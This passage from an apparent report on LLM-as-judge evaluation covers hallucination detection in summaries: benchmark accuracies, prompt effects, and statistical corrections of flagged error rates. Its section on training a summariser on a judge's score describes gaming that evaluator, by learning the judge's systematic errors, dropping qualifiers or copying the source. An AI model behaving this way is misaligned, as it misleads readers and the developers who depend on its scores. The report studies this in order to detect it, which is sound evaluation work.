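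Tamber and colleagues also ran the same judges on three less selective collections. AggreFact contains news summaries by older systems, RAGTruth contains summaries by chatbots from 2023, and TofuEval covers meetings. They ran each judge with two prompts, one from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark and one from an earlier study by Luo, Xie and Ananiadou.

| Judge and prompt | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
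|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FACTS | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, Luo | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, FACTS | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini, Luo | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, FACTS | 71.6% | 74.0% | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Luo | 78.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 58.3% |

Even o3-mini, which was not used to choose the FaithBench cases, had its worst results on them with both prompts. The errors in FaithBench are therefore hard for judges in general, not just for the five used to choose the cases.

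The judge's balanced accuracy rose to 84.0% with FaithJudge, a method that shows it nine other summaries of the same article with experts' notes on their errors. It correctly flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted claims and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. The method suits a fixed test for comparing models, but few people who need a paper summarised have nine annotated summaries of it. Some of the gain may also come from different models making the same mistake about the same article, in which case the notes already identify the mistake.

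Neither study covers the leading models of 2026. Repeating either study with those models would also require new cases, because detectors may now disagree on different errors than they did in 2024.

Some errors that judges appear to share are errors in the human labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* examined cases from SummEval and QAGS in which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the human label. Two new reviewers, who had read the models' reasons, sided with the models in 55 of 63 cases from SummEval and 15 of 21 from QAGS. The two judges also leaned in opposite directions, with Gemini flagging many more summaries than GPT-5 Mini.

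### Prompts and labels that change the verdict

The table above also shows that changing the prompt moved Qwen2.5's balanced accuracy on TofuEval by nearly 15 points. No prompt was best on every collection. The FACTS prompt helped GPT-4o and o3-mini on FaithBench but hurt both on RAGTruth and TofuEval. A prompt chosen on one collection may therefore work poorly for summaries of papers.

How a judge's prompt defines an error may matter more than how the prompt is laid out. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) gave judges 900 answers to general questions, each with a short reference answer. They used one prompt to check whether the reference supported everything in the answer, and another to check only for contradictions and false statements. With GPT-5 Mini as the judge, changing the definition made a detectable difference,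 but rewriting either prompt in the other's format did not.

Judges also applied the same definition differently. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of the answers written by Mistral 7B, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 54%. Under the factual prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 59% and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 52%. Human raters, who were looking for factual errors, flagged 51%.

GPT-5.4 may have been right to flag so many answers, because a true detail missing from the reference is strictly unsupported. A full paper supports far more details than a one-line reference, so the gap would probably be smaller for summaries. Still, two leading judges can give very different hallucination rates for the same text because one counts harmless additions and the other mostly doesn't. Running either judge repeatedly would not reveal this difference.

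The choice of labels also affects a judge's accuracy, and finer labels help only if the judge can distinguish the categories. When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a third option for FaithJudge, the judge labelled only 10 of 84 benign summaries correctly and labelled 51 of them consistent. The number of summaries with unwanted claims that it labelled correctly also fell, from 322 to 294.

### Training a summariser on a judge's score

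A judge's errors matter more when a developer uses its scores to improve a summariser. The simplest way to do this is to generate several drafts and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the drafts' true faithfulness and the judge's errors follow independent normal distributions with the same standard deviation. On average, the best-scoring of 16 drafts will score 2.5 of these standard deviations above the mean, but its true faithfulness will be only 1.25 above the mean. The rest of the apparent gain comes from judge errors in that draft's favour.

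A model judge's random errors favour one kind of sentence on one occasion and another on the next, so averaging more runs reduces their effect. They also mostly cancel when a summariser is trained on the judge's scores, because training selects between summaries many thousands of times. Systematic errors favour the same kind of sentence every time, so the summariser learns to write more sentences of that kind.

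If, for example, a judge passes "Velorin reduces night-time symptoms in people with asthma", training does not reward the summariser for keeping the paper's qualifiers "mild" and "twelve weeks". If generic statements also score slightly higher than precise ones, training will teach the summariser to drop the qualifiers. The judge's average score would rise while the summaries became less faithful.

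A summariser can also raise its faithfulness score by copying. Tamber and colleagues note that a model that copied the whole article would avoid hallucinations, so copying should not lower a score based on faithfulness alone. Developers therefore need a second measure for length, coverage or rewording, but the summariser may learn to exploit that measure too.

Two studies discussed earlier provide the closest evidence, though neither trained a summariser on a faithfulness score. In Elicit's test, GPT-4 rated revisions based on its own critiques much more favourably than ChatGPT did. Tulu 3 reversed claims on safety-related topics more often after preference training, so rewarding what raters like can make summaries less faithful.

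A developer can check whether a summariser has learned the errors of the judge used as its reward by also scoring its summaries with a second judge kept out of training. If only the reward judge's scores rise, the summariser has probably learned that judge's errors. If both judges' scores rise, the summaries may be better, or the judges may share the same errors. Experts could distinguish these cases by checking a sample of summaries from before and after training, provided they don't overlook the same missing conditions that the judges do.

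## Estimating an error rate from a judge's verdicts

A judge misses some unsupported claims and flags some supported ones, so the share it flags can differ from the share that is unsupported. Researchers can have experts label a sample of the claims, use the labels to estimate how often the judge makes each mistake, and correct the flagged share.

### From flagged claims to unsupported claims

Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. Balanced accuracy (the average of the two) and kappa can't replace them here, because each combines both kinds of mistake into one number.

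If *θ* is the true share of unsupported claims, the flags come partly from those claims and partly from false alarms:

flagged rate = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *θ* gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula with imperfect blood tests to estimate how many people have had an infection. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

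If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and flags 30% of claims, the corrected rate of unsupported claims is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 28.6%. In 1,000 claims, the judge misses 57 of the 286 unsupported ones and wrongly flags 71 of the 714 supported ones, so its mistakes nearly cancel. They cancel exactly when a third of the claims are unsupported. The judge flags too few claims when the true rate is higher than that, and too many when it is lower.

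A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, exactly the true share, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. With the same error rates, it would have flagged 26% of a set in which only 5% of the tweets were hateful.

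Other judges are too lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of research with 14 models, reports that the judges recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If 30% of claims were unsupported, a judge with a specificity of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.25 would flag only about 10% of claims.

### When errors are rare

Suppose the first judge, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90, checks a better summariser, for which only 2% of claims are unsupported. Of 1,000 claims, it flags 16 of the 20 unsupported ones and 98 of the 980 supported ones. The flagged rate is 11.4%, nearly six times the true rate. Just 14% of the flags are right, compared with 76% when 28.6% of the claims were unsupported.

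A judge of fixed quality thus becomes less informative as summarisers improve. If a new summariser halves the share of unsupported claims from 4% to 2%, the flagged rate falls only from 12.8% to 11.4%. The difference becomes statistically significant at about 4,200 claims per summariser, compared with about 560 if the labels were error-free.

When errors are rare, specificity matters more than sensitivity. Raising this judge's sensitivity to 0.90 would catch two more errors per 1,000 claims, but raising its specificity to 0.95 would remove 49 false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern for rare violations of content rules.

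A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, also can't be assumed to carry over from one set of summaries to another. Elicit's two-thirds adjustment relied on a precision figure. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated hallucination rates in 30 languages from a detector's precision and recall (another name for sensitivity). It measured both on answers into which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors. If ordinary answers contain fewer errors, the detector's precision on them is lower and the estimated rates are too high.

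### Measuring sensitivity and specificity

Researchers usually measure the two rates by having experts label a random sample of claims from the summaries being evaluated, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity is then the share of claims the experts labeled unsupported that the judge flagged, and specificity is the share of claims they labeled supported that it passed. The corrected figure estimates what the experts would have found in the full set, so it leaves out any errors they tend to overlook.

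Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this sample. (They treat a correct answer as the thing to detect, so their "sensitivity" is specificity here.) If the judge has checked a very large number of claims, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√(*θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1),

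where *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the sample. In the first example, 200 labelled claims would include about 57 unsupported ones. The standard error is 3.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 35%. Running the judge on more summaries would not narrow it.

Narrowing the interval to 10 points would take about 350 labels. Lee and colleagues mention about 200 for a similar judge, but the corrected accuracy in their example is zero, so cutting off the impossible negative values shortens their interval.

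A weak judge makes this much worse, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. That divisor is 0.70 for the judge above but only 0.24 for one with a balanced accuracy of 62%, about what the better detectors scored on FaithBench. The formula gives no answer when the divisor is zero, as it is for a judge that flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an automatic check on a food-ordering agent that flagged none of 100 conversations in which reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The output of the model behind the check often mentioned such problems, but the software failed a conversation only for crashes and similar faults.

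When errors are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them to estimate the judge's sensitivity precisely. If 2% of claims are unsupported, 200 random claims will include about four. If the judge flags three of those four, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

Experts can find more errors by labelling a larger share of the flagged claims than of the passed ones, but the calculation must then weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a judge flags 1,140 of 10,000 claims. Experts check 100 flagged claims and find 14 unsupported, then check 200 passed claims and find one. Scaling these results up gives about 160 unsupported claims among the flagged and 44 among the passed, so the error rate is 2.0%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 90%. Pooling the 300 labels without weights would give a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity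 of 70%, and the correction formula would then return a negative error rate. Even the weighted estimate is imprecise, because 44 of the estimated 204 errors come from one labelled claim.

### Rates from other texts and other models

Taking a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a published benchmark is unreliable, though it would be less work. Godbole and Jia (2025) show this in *Verify with Caution*, where they tested judges on 14 sets of human-labelled text from LLM-AggreFact. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's results on four of them.

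| Text | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles (older systems) | 28.8% | 97.8% |
| Summaries of BBC articles (XSum) | 78.6% | 72.3% |
| Summaries of media interviews | 40.7% | 96.3% |
| ChatGPT's answers to questions | 85.5% | 74.4% |

In one system's interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 11.7% of the claims, while people had marked 19.7% as unsupported. The correction formula gives 21.6%, close to the human figure, when it uses the rates for interviews, but −31% when it uses the rates for BBC articles. Both sets are summaries of journalism, so there is little reason to expect rates from either to suit summaries of clinical trials.

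The error rate a judge reports can also vary between models that summarise the same texts. In the interview set, people found error rates from 18.6% to 20.4% across the six systems, and no pair differed significantly. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6.3% of one system's claims and 11% to 13% of the others', which produced five significant differences that did not appear in the human labels.

A judge's sensitivity may also differ between older and newer models' summaries. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) found that much of the recent progress in detecting errors had been on summaries by outdated systems. If newer models make subtler errors, the judge will miss a larger share of them.

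Correcting an estimate with the wrong rates can make it less accurate. Godbole and Jia measured MiniCheck-7B's rates on GPT-3.5's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, then used them to correct the estimates for five other models. The estimates' average error rose from 4.5 points to 65.6. GPT-3.5 had made the fewest errors of the six models, so its summaries contained too few to measure how often MiniCheck-7B caught them. Godbole and Jia advise against using the best system to measure a checker's rates.

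*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of rates for the judge widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

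### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's flagged rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes that rate on the full set and subtracts the difference between the judge's and the experts' rates on the labelled sample. Suppose experts find 28% of 200 sampled claims unsupported, and the judge flags 31% of the same claims and 30% of the full set. The estimate is 30 − (31 − 28), or 27%.

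A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' figure and adjusts it by a fraction *λ* of the difference between the judge's two flagged rates:

estimate = experts' rate + *λ* × (judge's rate in full set − judge's rate in sample).

The software chooses *λ* to make the result as precise as possible. For the judge with 0.80 and 0.90, *λ* would be about 0.68, which gives 28 + 0.68 × (30 − 31), or 27.3%. For a judge that only guesses, *λ* is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' labels.

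In the example with 200 labels, the margin of error is 6.6 points with the correction formula, 6.3 with the experts' labels alone and 4.5 with PPI++. Even with a fairly good judge, the formula can therefore give a less precise estimate than the experts' labels alone.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots. They used a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample and repeated the test 1,000 times. Some uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The correction formula's intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they gave almost no information about a number between 0 and 1.

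But the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone have given an interval roughly 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so these judges apparently added nothing. Lee and colleagues similarly found, using the correction formula, that none of the seven judges they tested on such votes gave a more precise result than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

The correction formula has one advantage over prediction-powered inference. It remains valid if the error rate changes but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a laboratory labels a sample from its old summariser and finds that 28.6% of claims are unsupported, while the judge flags 30%. It then tests a new summariser, and the judge flags 11.4%. The formula gives the correct rate of 2%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old difference of 1.4 points and gives 10%. Since sensitivity and specificity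 often change too, fresh labels for each new summariser are safer with either method.

### Ranking systems, estimating a rate and clearing one summary

Ranking requires the least, because flagged rates need no correction if the judge is better than guessing and has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system. Under those conditions, a higher error rate always means a higher expected flagged rate. The evidence should show that the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't vary between systems and that it can distinguish systems with similar error rates. A high correlation with human rankings may not show this, because it can come mainly from identifying weak systems, as with SummEval. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes the same problem for search engines.

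Estimating an error rate requires expert labels for the same kind of summaries, and a G-EVAL average can't replace them. An average of 4.2 could mean that every summary scored 4.2, perhaps for one small error each, or that 80% scored 5 and 20% scored 1. Chen and colleagues show that an average rating can be wrong even if the judge puts every item in the right category, because the numbers assigned to the categories may not match the quantity being estimated. With an expert-labelled sample, researchers can estimate the error rate at each score and use the scores in prediction-powered inference, but they still need the labels to relate scores to errors.

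Confirming that a single summary has no unsupported claims is the hardest task. If a summary has 20 independent claims, each with a 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance of at least one error is 33%. If a judge that catches 80% of unsupported claims and passes 90% of supported ones passes all 20, that chance falls to about 9%. But the judge would pass all 20 claims in only about 9% of such summaries, and someone would have to check the flagged claims in the rest. Adding judges does not guarantee a correct verdict, since Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) warn in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that a majority vote can be unreliable for an individual item even when the judges largely agree.

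A G-EVAL average over many summaries doesn't identify which ones contain errors, and a single G-EVAL score is too imprecise to establish that a summary has none. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts intervals around such scores, using human-rated summaries to work out how wide an interval must be to contain the human rating 90% of the time. In *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), the two methods that most consistently reached 90% often needed intervals more than 3.8 points wide, which exclude almost no ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.
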